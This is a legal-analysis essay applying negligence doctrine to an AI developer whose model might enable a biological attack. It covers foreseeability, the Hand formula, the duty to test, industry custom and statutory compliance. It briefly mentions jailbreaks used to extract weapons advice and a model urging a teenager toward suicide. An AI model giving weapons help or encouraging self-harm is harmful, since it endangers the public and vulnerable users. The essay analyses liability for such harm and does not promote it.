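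Wright (2008), in *The refreshing SCC*, a message to a mailing list for torts scholars, reads the two decisions together. On this reading, a risk is foreseeable if it is real and not far-fetched, even if very unlikely, and whether the defendant should have done something about it is a separate question. English courts still treat these as separate questions. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, reports a judgment that a London council did not have to warn people on a park path about a nearby cricket match. An accident was foreseeable, but the court also had to consider how likely and serious it was and what the council could have done.

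A mass-casualty attack that had a 1% chance on the day of release is improbable but foreseeable. Its low probability matters only when a court decides whether the developer should have taken more precautions. Judges sometimes use "probable" to mean foreseeable as well as likely. In *Wagon Mound No. 1*, the Privy Council said that people are responsible for the probable consequences of their acts because a reasonable person ought to have foreseen them.

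The cricket club could estimate its risk from decades of matches, but the developer has no comparable record and cannot get a probability from an inconclusive test. The developer's position is closer to that of the ship's engineer, who should have known that the oil could burn but could not calculate how often it would.

### What "we cannot rule it out" proves

The developer could also compare itself to the anaesthetist in the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous, so he checked every ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that a crack could escape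 inspection. Lord Justice Denning said the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and it found no negligence because other competent anaesthetists at the time did not know this either.

Like Dr Graham, the developer knew of a grave danger, checked for it and found nothing definite. But Dr Graham was sure he could not have missed a crack, whereas the developer knows its tests can miss a capability and has said so publicly. The developer is more like an anaesthetist who had read the 1951 textbook containing the first warning of the problem to British doctors. Denning thought a court could fairly find hospitals negligent if they carried on as before after that warning. The comparison isn't exact, because the textbook contained an instruction to hospitals to give up a practice they could easily replace, and the developer's statement contains none.

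The victims' lawyers would show the jury the developer's statement that it could not rule out the danger. The statement proves that the developer had thought about the kind of harm that later occurred, so it would be very hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It does not prove that the model had the capability or that the developer believed it did.

The developer might reply that "cannot rule out" is a scientist's phrase, and that nobody can rule out anything completely. Lord Reid's distinction between a real risk and a mere possibility that would never influence a reasonable person allows for this reply. But the developer added safeguards because of the doubt, so the possibility evidently influenced it. This does not prove that the risk was real, since a cautious company may guard against dangers that a reasonable one would ignore. A company that writes "cannot rule out" after its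 experts disagreed and its model scored close to a threshold has admitted more than one that writes the same words about every model it releases.

When the jury considers breach, the same statement becomes evidence of care. The developer's lawyers would probably do best to concede that the attack was foreseeable and use the tests and safeguards to argue that the release was reasonable. If they denied that anyone could have foreseen the attack, they would have a harder time explaining the safeguards and would risk looking dishonest.

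Deleting the statement would have done little to help the developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Its tests and the risk category in its safety framework would still show that it was worried about biological weapons, and it chose that category because it thought such harm possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that warnings from AI experts and acknowledgements by the companies will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable.

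Public warnings by a company's leaders have a similar but weaker effect. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A plaintiff could use it to show that these companies took catastrophic risk seriously. But a general warning about AI is weak evidence of whether a particular model, released years later, could help with a particular kind of weapon. A jury should give more weight to that model's test results.

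Statutory definitions matter most for dangers that a company has left out of its own framework. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by an unsupervised model that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer subject to that law could not credibly claim that no one had thought of a model stealing money on its own initiative. The definition is not evidence that any particular model is likely to do so.

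### Dangers predicted but never tested, and dangers nobody imagined

A developer might never have tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, although published research had warned that similar models might. Its lack of evidence that the model had this capability would not make an attack unforeseeable, because courts consider what a defendant ought to have known as well as what it knew. In *Wagon Mound No. 2*, Lord Reid thought the ship's engineer probably ought to have known that furnace oil had caught fire on water before.

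How much published warning it takes to make a danger foreseeable depends on who should have read it. In *Roe*, some hospitals already dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have revealed the leaks, and American publications had mentioned colouring it. The Court of Appeal still excused Dr Graham, who had never heard of this precaution and was following a method a senior colleague had introduced. A court would expect more of a frontier developer, which employs specialists in the subject and may have published some of the research itself. But one speculative blog post would not make a danger foreseeable, especially if most experts had considered the idea and rejected it.

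*Roe* and *Wagon Mound No. 1* protect a developer from liability for a danger that nobody had imagined. Suppose a model recommends two common garden sprays to a man with an insect problem, and they react in a way unknown to chemists, producing a gas that kills his neighbours. No competent expert could have warned the developer, so it should not be liable. Now suppose a terrorist asks the same model for a poison gas, and it discovers the same reaction. The victims would have a much better claim, because developers have worried for years about a model inventing a chemical weapon for a terrorist. The kind of harm was foreseeable even though the specific reaction was not.

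A victim of the garden sprays would need to show more than that developers know their models acquire abilities nobody predicted, and so should foresee surprises in general. "Something may go wrong" is too broad to describe a kind of harm. If it were enough, the rule in *Wagon Mound No. 1* would protect almost no one who works with new technology.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far this protection goes. Weil contends that negligence "has no purchase" when harm comes from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless if a substantial risk of harmful behaviour remained, and that a jury would be more likely to punish a developer that pleads helplessness than to excuse it. Ramakrishnan's reply works for the biological case,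 where everyone knew what might go wrong but not whether it would. For the garden sprays, Weil seems right that negligence offers no remedy, since neither delay nor a safeguard against known dangers would have looked necessary to anyone.

### The duty to investigate

A company cannot make a danger unforeseeable by declining to look for it. The classic American authority is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), in which a federal appeals court applied Texas law. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for more than 30 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant they had to keep up with scientific research and test their own products in proportion to the danger. None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

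Borel won on strict liability rather than negligence, but the court made the duty to warn depend on what a manufacturer could have foreseen. Ordinary negligence law also expects people with special knowledge and skill to use them, so a developer would gain little by arguing that an AI model is not a product.

The duty to investigate is harder to apply when no reliable test exists. Asbestos makers could have measured the dust and examined workers' lungs, but a developer cannot test its model by letting strangers try to build a weapon with it. A reasonable developer would still collect indirect evidence, ask outside specialists to check its reasoning, or release the model first to a small group of vetted users. A developer that does what a competent expert would do has met its duty to investigate, even if doubt remains.

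Victims who claim that a developer should have run a test must also show that the test would have made a difference. If the best available study would have been inconclusive, the developer can argue that it would have released the model with the same safeguards anyway. The duty to investigate therefore has the least effect where the science is weakest. Victims would then do better to argue that a company that knows it cannot measure a danger should not release its model as though the danger were small.

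Ramakrishnan supports that kind of argument with *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. The developer would answer that it should have known only that its model might be dangerous, and that a model with millions of legitimate users does not meet the court's standard of being too harmful for anyone to use.

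The Pennsylvania court applied the same rule to a company that *continues* to sell a drug, which helps the 80 victims more. If, nine months after the model's release, independent researchers published a way to extract weapons advice from it, the developer would know more than it did at release. Leaving the model online unchanged for another five months could be negligent even if the original release was not.

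### Whether liability punishes looking

One of Ramakrishnan's main objections to relying on tort law to govern AI is that lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks. Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate their products too closely, since bad news frightens customers. Lawsuits add to these reasons because a company that studies a danger may create the evidence that its product caused an injury. It also creates proof that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation not to investigate.

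He thinks the problem is worse for AI in two ways. Regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test for hazards or report them, but frontier developers face much less of this pressure. Outsiders also cannot easily test for hazards themselves, because the developers have most of the expertise and control access to the models. Some of the most serious dangers, including help with biological weapons, are still poorly understood.

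Some invented figures illustrate when a developer has an incentive not to test. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would lead to a claim for $400 million. A developer that ran no tests would lose the lawsuit 30% of the time, so its expected liability is 1% × 30% × $400 million, or $1.2 million. If it commissions a study, there is a 70% chance of inconclusive results, with which it would lose 50% of the time, and a 30% chance of reassuring results, with which it would lose 10% of the time. Its overall chance of losing is then 38%, and its expected liability is $1.52 million. The study adds $320,000 in expected liability, on top of the researchers' fees.

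If juries instead held untested releases negligent 60% of the time, a developer that ran no tests would face an expected liability of $2.4 million, and the study would save it $880,000. In this example, testing reduces liability whenever a developer that ran no tests would lose more than 38% of the time. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that a developer who finds a danger can fix it and make an attack less likely.

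Strict liability would not remove the problem, because victims would still need to prove that the model caused their injuries, and a company would still have a reason not to collect evidence of this. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it runs the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, which is riskier, there may be no logs, and victims are less likely to win. Under negligence law, a jury can at least hold that choice against the developer.

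*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can lower liability and make insurance easier to get. This is evidence that courts and insurers reward careful companies. But nuclear operators have to satisfy inspectors and keep records whatever their lawyers advise, so the research is weaker evidence about a company that can choose whether to look for risks at all.

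The duty to test is the most useful corrective within negligence law. When several leading developers publish the results of virology tests, a rival that runs none will struggle to explain why, and its ignorance will not protect it. This should lead most developers to run the tests that are already standard, but it does little to encourage new research. Victims would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have invented the missing experiment, and a developer that pioneers one takes on a legal risk that its rivals avoid.

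In many states, courts can also award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards a serious danger, which can include deciding not to investigate it. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against the maker of a tampon that had caused toxic shock syndrome, partly because the company had tested it inadequately. Victims have a strong case for punitive damages if a manager cancelled a proposed study for fear of the results, but a weak one if nobody ever proposed the study, because they would find no message or memo showing a conscious choice. A company that wants to remain ignorant can also discourage its staff from writing things down.

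Other rules protect safety records directly. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from proving negligence by pointing to improvements that a defendant made after the injury. The developer could therefore strengthen its safeguards after the attack without giving the victims evidence of negligence. But the rule does not cover tests and warnings from before the attack, which are the records at issue here. Some courts have recognised a privilege for a company's candid self-criticism, but a federal appeals court refused to apply it to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992). Congress went further for medicine in 2005 by protecting certain reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations.

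A similar law for AI would make developers more willing to write down their doubts and share them with one another. But it would not give them a reason to run tests, and it would take away some of the victims' best evidence. It would also be hard to reconcile with the reporting duties in the disclosure laws. A compromise would protect reports that developers share confidentially about newly discovered dangers, while leaving the underlying test results open to victims.

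Ramakrishnan suggests stronger measures that only a legislature could adopt. A developer that negligently injured someone might owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but would still depend on an injury and a successful lawsuit.

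For these reasons he concludes that governments must require developers to investigate their models before harm occurs and empower independent experts or officials to check the work. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. A regulator could order an experiment that none of a developer's rivals has run, regardless of how the results might affect a later lawsuit. But a regulator can also avoid awkward questions. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

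## When releasing a model under uncertainty breaches reasonable care

Most useful activities carry risks that nobody has ruled out, and negligence law allows people to run those risks if they take the precautions whose benefits justify the burden. A developer that foresees a possible attack therefore does not have to take every precaution that might prevent it. The 80 victims have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not, such as testing for longer, adding a stronger safeguard or withholding the model.

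### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known way of deciding which precautions are worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge should bear part of the loss. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Workers from two other companies had failed to secure it properly. But the barge's own attendant had left the previous evening and was still away 21 hours later, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call on two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

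Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if she did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

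Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists now compare the burden with the amount of risk that the precaution removes. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, write this as

*B* < Δ*P* × *L*

where Δ*P* is the reduction in probability. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost $1,000, and the victim could halve that chance by spending $40. Doing so would save $50 on average, so a victim who does not spend the money is negligent. If the victim does spend it, the injurer need not spend $60 to remove the remaining risk, because that too would save only $50. The value of a precaution therefore depends on which others people have already taken.

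### The formula applied to a release

Suppose, with invented figures, that a biological attack would cause $100 billion of harm. The developer could add a $5 million safeguard that halves the risk, or delay the release at a cost of $200 million and remove 80% of it. Considered separately, each precaution becomes necessary above a certain probability:

- Safeguard: $5 million < 0.5 × *P* × $100 billion, so *P* must exceed 0.01%.
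- Delay: $200 million < 0.8 × *P* × $100 billion, so *P* must exceed 0.25%.

Now suppose the tests are so inconclusive that the probability of an attack could be anything from 0.001% to 1%.

| Probability of an attack | Average saving from the $5 million safeguard | Average saving from the $200 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $80 million |
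| 1% | $500 million | $800 million |

The developer could reasonably skip both precautions if the risk is at the bottom of the range, but skipping either would be careless if it is at the top. Whether the release was negligent therefore depends on where in the range the risk falls, which the tests did not settle.

The loss in this calculation is the harm a developer could have expected from an attack, rather than the harm that followed. If a court instead used the $400 million that 80 victims might recover, reasonable care would require the delay only if the chance of an attack was above 62.5%. The victims' lawyers would therefore need evidence of how many people such a weapon could have reached, even though their clients' injuries are already proved.

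Even expensive precautions are easy to justify when the probability of catastrophe is known to be near the top of the range. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer facing a possible $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can spend $50 million on a safety programme that leaves a 0.5% risk, or $200 million on one that leaves a 0.1% risk. The second programme costs $150 million more but reduces the expected loss by a further $800 million.

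### What a court could do with the doubt

A court could use its best estimate of the probability, but the same evidence supports several estimates. The midpoint of the range is about 0.5%, which would make the delay necessary. If the probability is equally likely to fall between 0.001% and 0.01%, between 0.01% and 0.1%, or between 0.1% and 1%, the average is about 0.14%, which would not make it necessary. The test results don't show which average is right. But both are far above the 0.01% needed to justify the safeguard, so the victims' case is much stronger on cheap precautions than on expensive ones.

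A court could instead assume the worst and use the 1% figure. That would protect the public, but it would make almost any release after limited testing negligent, since even 300 clean trials leave an upper bound of 1%. It would also relieve the victims of their burden of proving that the risk was unreasonable, because a high upper bound shows only that it might have been.

The remaining question is whether the developer should have paid to find out more. Suppose a $20 million study would reveal whether the probability of catastrophe was 1% or 0.001%, and experts thought there was a 14% chance it was 1%. The average is still about 0.14%, so on the existing evidence a delay costs more than it saves. But if the probability turned out to be 1%, the developer would delay, avoiding $800 million in expected harm at a cost of $200 million. A 14% chance of that $600 million gain is worth $84 million,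 which is more than the study costs, so a developer that released the model without the study would be careless.

This approach suits negligence law best because the court can judge the developer by how it responded to its uncertainty, without treating that uncertainty as resolved. It works only if a useful study exists. Otherwise, the court still has to choose a probability.

### Objections to pricing a catastrophe

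Hand came to distrust the arithmetic in his own formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability of harm are never available. He called attempts to put numbers on negligence "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor matters in a given case. His objection applies more strongly to AI catastrophes than to barges breaking loose, which happens fairly often. In 2025 Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that there were few if any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Experts for a developer and a victim could therefore both calculate correctly and reach results that differ a thousandfold.

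The formula is also open to a moral objection because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths, even though a society can recover far more easily from ten deaths than from 10,000. A court could give a catastrophe extra weight, but the formula doesn't specify how much. The formula also lets a company impose a risk on strangers, who may get nothing in return, whenever the total benefits are large enough.

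Juries rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Showing jurors its calculations might also hurt a developer's case. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives the improvement would save.

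The formula is still a good guide to which arguments are worth making. Victims who argue that the developer should have added a $5 million safeguard can win without showing that an attack was likely, but they need much better evidence of the danger if they argue that it should have accepted a delay costing $200 million.

### Whether keeping the model back counts as a precaution

Weil doubts that victims can win by arguing that the developer should not have released the model at all. He thinks that in negligence cases courts ask how carefully someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it, and that existing law does not treat declining to build or deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution.

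A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the shops exposes more pedestrians to danger than one who goes straight there, but Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing the longer route. This example supports Weil's point. The Restatement also gives Weil some support, because it allows a court to consider a no-duty rule when a plaintiff's only complaint is that the defendant manufactured a product.

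But Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a dangerous model can just as naturally be described as carelessness in the business of releasing models. He also thinks that courts don't treat driving itself as negligent because society accepts its ordinary risks, and that society has not accepted the release of AI systems that might do serious harm. In *Bolton v. Stone*, Lord Reid said that if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

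The closest American authority is *Lance v. Wyeth*, a case about the diet drug Redux. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Redux in April 1996 with a prominent warning about a dangerous lung condition. Catherine Lance took it for several months in 1997 and died of that condition in 2004. As Justice Saylor described the claim, Lance's mother argued that Wyeth should never have put the drug on the market. She did not complain about the warning. Wyeth replied that judges and juries lack the knowledge, resources and mandate to decide what a drug is worth.

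Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the claim against Wyeth go ahead. Bexis (2014), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, quotes the court's description of a manufacturer's duty as a "continuum" that runs from giving a warning to taking a product off the market. Mondaq's *Lance v. Wyeth* adds that the court did not make a safer alternative design an absolute requirement. This answers part of Weil's objection, since a plaintiff may not need to explain how the company could have made the drug safe. Wyeth could point to a regulator's approval, which American AI developers generally lack.

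However, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) warned that the decision was narrower than some of its language suggests. And few AI models would meet the court's test of being too harmful for anyone to use.

Wyeth also relied on a passage in an older Restatement. Under that passage, a company may be justified in selling a new drug before there is enough experience to give any "assurance of safety", if the experience so far supports selling it and the company gives proper warnings. The passage limits strict liability, not negligence, but an AI developer could cite it to show that the law allows some releases under uncertainty. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a patient can read the warning and decide whether the drug is worth the risk, while the 80 victims had no such choice.

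### Limiting who gets the model

Cases on negligent entrustment (supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it) are a closer analogy to releasing a model than *Lance* is. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man who was very drunk, and he shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could sue the shop. The rifle was not defective, and the only relevant precaution was refusing to sell it.

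But the shop assistant could see the buyer, while a developer with millions of users knows little about most of them, so *Moning v. Alfono* (1977) is more useful to the victims. An 11-year-old boy fired a slingshot and blinded a playmate in one eye. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a jury could decide whether the manufacturer and sellers had been negligent in marketing slingshots directly to children. The companies had chosen to supply children, although they knew nothing about this boy.

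The 80 victims could similarly argue that the developer should have given the model's biological abilities only to vetted laboratories, at least at first, without having to persuade a jury that nobody should have the model. The developer would reply that sellers of ordinary goods do not have to screen their customers. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that buyers hold a driving licence. That reply is weaker if the developer already has user accounts and has tested whether its model can help with weapons.

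Developers sometimes restrict access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic held back the public release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Mythos had by then found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the public gained some protection before getting access to the model.

Restricted release can be worthwhile when a full delay is not. In the invented example, if the developer has already added the $5 million safeguard, half the risk is gone, and the $200 million delay is necessary only if the original probability was above 0.5%. Suppose that starting with vetted users for three months would cost $20 million and remove 40% of the remaining risk, because outside researchers would find weaknesses before criminals could. This restriction would be necessary if the original probability was above 0.1%. On the estimate of 0.14%, a reasonable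 developer would restrict the release but would not have to postpone it.

### The model's benefits to other people

The burden of a precaution includes everyone's losses from it, not only the developer's lost profit. If a delay deprives doctors of a diagnostic tool for three months, their patients' losses count against the delay. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main advantages of negligence over strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes but cannot subtract the benefits to people who never pay for the model.

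These benefits can change the result. If the $200 million delay also cost outsiders $1 billion, reasonable care would require the delay only if the risk exceeded 1.5%, which is above the top of the range. A developer will therefore want to emphasize how its model might benefit medicine and science.

A court should count only the benefits that the particular precaution would have taken away, and the victims should insist on this narrower comparison. A delay only postpones the benefits. If a similar model is already on the market, patients lose only the extra benefit the new one would have given them. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses inconveniences virologists somewhat but doesn't affect people who use the model to write software.

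Defensive uses deserve the most weight in cybersecurity, because the skill an attacker uses to find a flaw also helps an engineer find and repair it. Ramakrishnan argues that as models with this skill spread, releasing another one might help defenders more than attackers, although he calls the balance an open empirical question. The argument is less persuasive for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software fix, which a company can often do in days. The scientists who would work on the vaccine are also few enough for an AI developer to vet before giving them access.

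For more ordinary skills, the benefits should often be decisive. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He suggests that judges be ready to dismiss many such claims early, because fear of lawsuits could make developers withhold useful abilities from everyone.

### When every developer takes the same risk

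The developer in the hypothetical case could defend itself by pointing out that its rivals also release models after inconclusive tests. The leading authority on this defence is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Hand again wrote the opinion. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that should have sent them into shelter. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left crews to bring their own.

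Hand ruled that the tugs' owner was liable. Good radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said courts must decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Choi applies the same rule to AI, but says a reasonable developer need not adopt research that is not yet well established in practice.

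An industry's customs are still evidence of what reasonable care requires. If no developer uses a certain test, it may be because the test is expensive or does not work. Hand accepted in the *Anna C* case that custom might sometimes settle questions such as whether a barge needed an attendant at night. But custom is most persuasive when the people at risk are customers, who can take their business to a safer company. Victims of a biological attack have no such influence over AI developers, and competition pushes each developer to release its models sooner.

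One careful company is enough to weaken the defence. The towing line that supplied radios showed that the precaution was practical, and a developer that holds back a dangerous model shows that delay is practical too. Codes of practice and published safety frameworks can also be evidence of what is practical.

A court is unlikely to accept a developer's argument that holding its model back would have achieved nothing because the attackers would have used a rival's. The argument has some force, because the formula counts only the risk that a precaution removes. But if five developers released similar models, each could make this argument by pointing to the other four, and none would be negligent.

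The argument is also flawed because every additional model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. Suppose they have a 10% chance of defeating each developer's safeguards, independently of the others. Their chance of defeating at least one set is 34% with four models available and 41% with five. The fifth developer has therefore made an attack noticeably more likely, even though the other four had already released their models.

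### Proving carelessness

Jurors know what careful driving looks like, but they would need the victims' experts to explain what a model's virology test results meant and what a competent developer would have done next. Ramakrishnan expects such experts to be hard to find. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and some former employees still own shares. The independent organisations that test models depend on the developers for access, and academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

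Fathom, an AI policy group, worries that a jury might have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorganised. By the time of the trial, the technology would have changed so much that the verdict might give other developers little guidance.

Some kinds of carelessness are easier to prove. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI says its testing was thorough, but if the family can prove these allegations, jurors will not need technical expertise to understand them. Victims of a biological attack would look for similar evidence in the developer's emails.

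Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the accident itself if such accidents do not normally happen without negligence. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a man hit in the street by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window did not have to show what the warehouse's staff had done wrong.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would apply similar reasoning to AI. If a model urged a teenager to kill himself, for example, that alone could get the family's case to a jury, which could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. He offers several definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, or behaviour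 that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

The biological attack fits this idea poorly. A model that answers a well-disguised question about viruses may be working as it should, since it would give a vaccine researcher the same answer. The victims could rely on the last definition and argue that the developer meant the model to refuse such requests. But that argument would make every successful jailbreak a malfunction, and even careful developers have not prevented all jailbreaks.

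An attack is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel is. Suppose that 90% of developers are careful, that a careful developer's model has a 0.1% chance of enabling an attack and that a careless developer's has a 0.4% chance. After an attack, the chance that the developer was careless rises from 10% to about 31%. The victims have to prove that carelessness was more likely than not, so the attack alone would not be enough. The inference would be stronger if the attackers had simply asked the model for help and received it, because a careful developer would rarely miss that flaw.

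### A professional standard

Most defendants have to meet a standard that the court sets, but doctors and lawyers usually have to do only what is customary in their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a respectable minority is enough. Choi suggests that this professional standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are safest. Developers would have to testify about their customs, which would make their methods more public. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

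This standard could decide the hypothetical developer's case. If most leading companies release models after inconclusive tests and rely on safeguards, then the release was customary and the victims lose. They would have a better chance under *The T.J. Hooper*, which lets a court find the custom itself careless.

Medicine also has features that make its customs worth trusting, including licensing, independent research and a duty to put patients first. The customs of a few companies competing to release the best model deserve much less trust. Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) proposes making AI engineering a similar profession, with licensed engineers who develop its technical standards. A court would have more reason to respect customs that engineers set independently of their employers, but no such profession exists yet.

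The professional standard could help victims who suffered only financial losses because, as Choi notes, the rule against recovering such losses does not apply to professional malpractice. But professionals owe most of their duties to their own clients, so a business that had never dealt with the developer might not benefit.

Courts have occasionally held even doctors negligent when they followed their profession's custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma because her eye doctors had not given her a simple pressure test. Doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless and the injury was severe. Few other courts have followed the decision, but the one-in-25,000 risk (0.004%) is near the bottom of the range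 that the hypothetical developer's tests did not rule out.

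## Whether compliance with a statute, code or safety framework is a defence

When victims sue a developer for releasing its model carelessly, the developer will usually be able to show that it followed some written rules, such as a disclosure law, an industry code or its own safety framework. The victims will look for a rule that it broke. The law favours the victims here, because breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove negligence, while obeying one is rarely enough to disprove it. Voluntary standards and company policies usually carry less weight than statutes, whichever side relies on them.

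### Breaking a statute

In most states, someone who breaks a safety law without an excuse is negligent, and the jury does not have to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), it applies only if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people the statute protects. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a textbook chapter, explains that the legislature has sometimes already specified the right standard of care, so a court can borrow it.

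The claim in the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) failed on the first condition. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that an animal-health order required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading among animals.

States differ in how much weight they give a violation. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. California courts have applied this rule to building codes only in limited situations, according to Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10I*, a set of notes for judges, treats speeding only as evidence that a jury may consider, but treats a violation of the state's careless-driving law as conclusive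 proof of negligence because that law incorporates the common-law standard of care.

Suppose again that the developer promised a second round of virology tests in its framework and then skipped it, in breach of California's SB 53. That statute protects the public from catastrophic risks, including biological attacks. If a court applied negligence per se, the victims would no longer need experts to testify that a careful company would have run the second round.

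The developer has a good reply, because the legislature never decided that a second round of tests was necessary. It told companies to keep promises they had written themselves, so a court has no legislative standard to adopt. A court is therefore more likely to treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness than as proof of it. The developer might also have an excuse under section 15 of the Restatement, which covers a defendant who took reasonable care to comply. That would help a company whose outside laboratory failed to finish the tests, but not one that cancelled them to meet a launch date.

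Victims may also have trouble relying on the New York and Illinois acts because neither creates a private right of action. In most states this does not stop them, since they are suing for negligence and using the statute only to define reasonable care. Some states are stricter. In *Taft v. Derricks* (2000), a woman fell from a stack of hay bales through a chute in a barn, and the trial judge told the jury to find the barn's owner negligent if he had broken a federal workplace-safety law. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals held that this instruction was wrong without some sign that the legislature had meant the statute to support civil liability.

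A violation that concerns only paperwork is unlikely to help the victims' claim in any jurisdiction. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient who became paralysed sued a chiropractor who was practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly, although the legislature later changed that rule for medicine. Similarly, if the developer published its model report a week late, the delay would not be evidence that the release was careless, and it would not have caused the attack.

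### Obeying a statute

Under section 16 of the same Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Section 288C of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* contains much the same rule. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as generally necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

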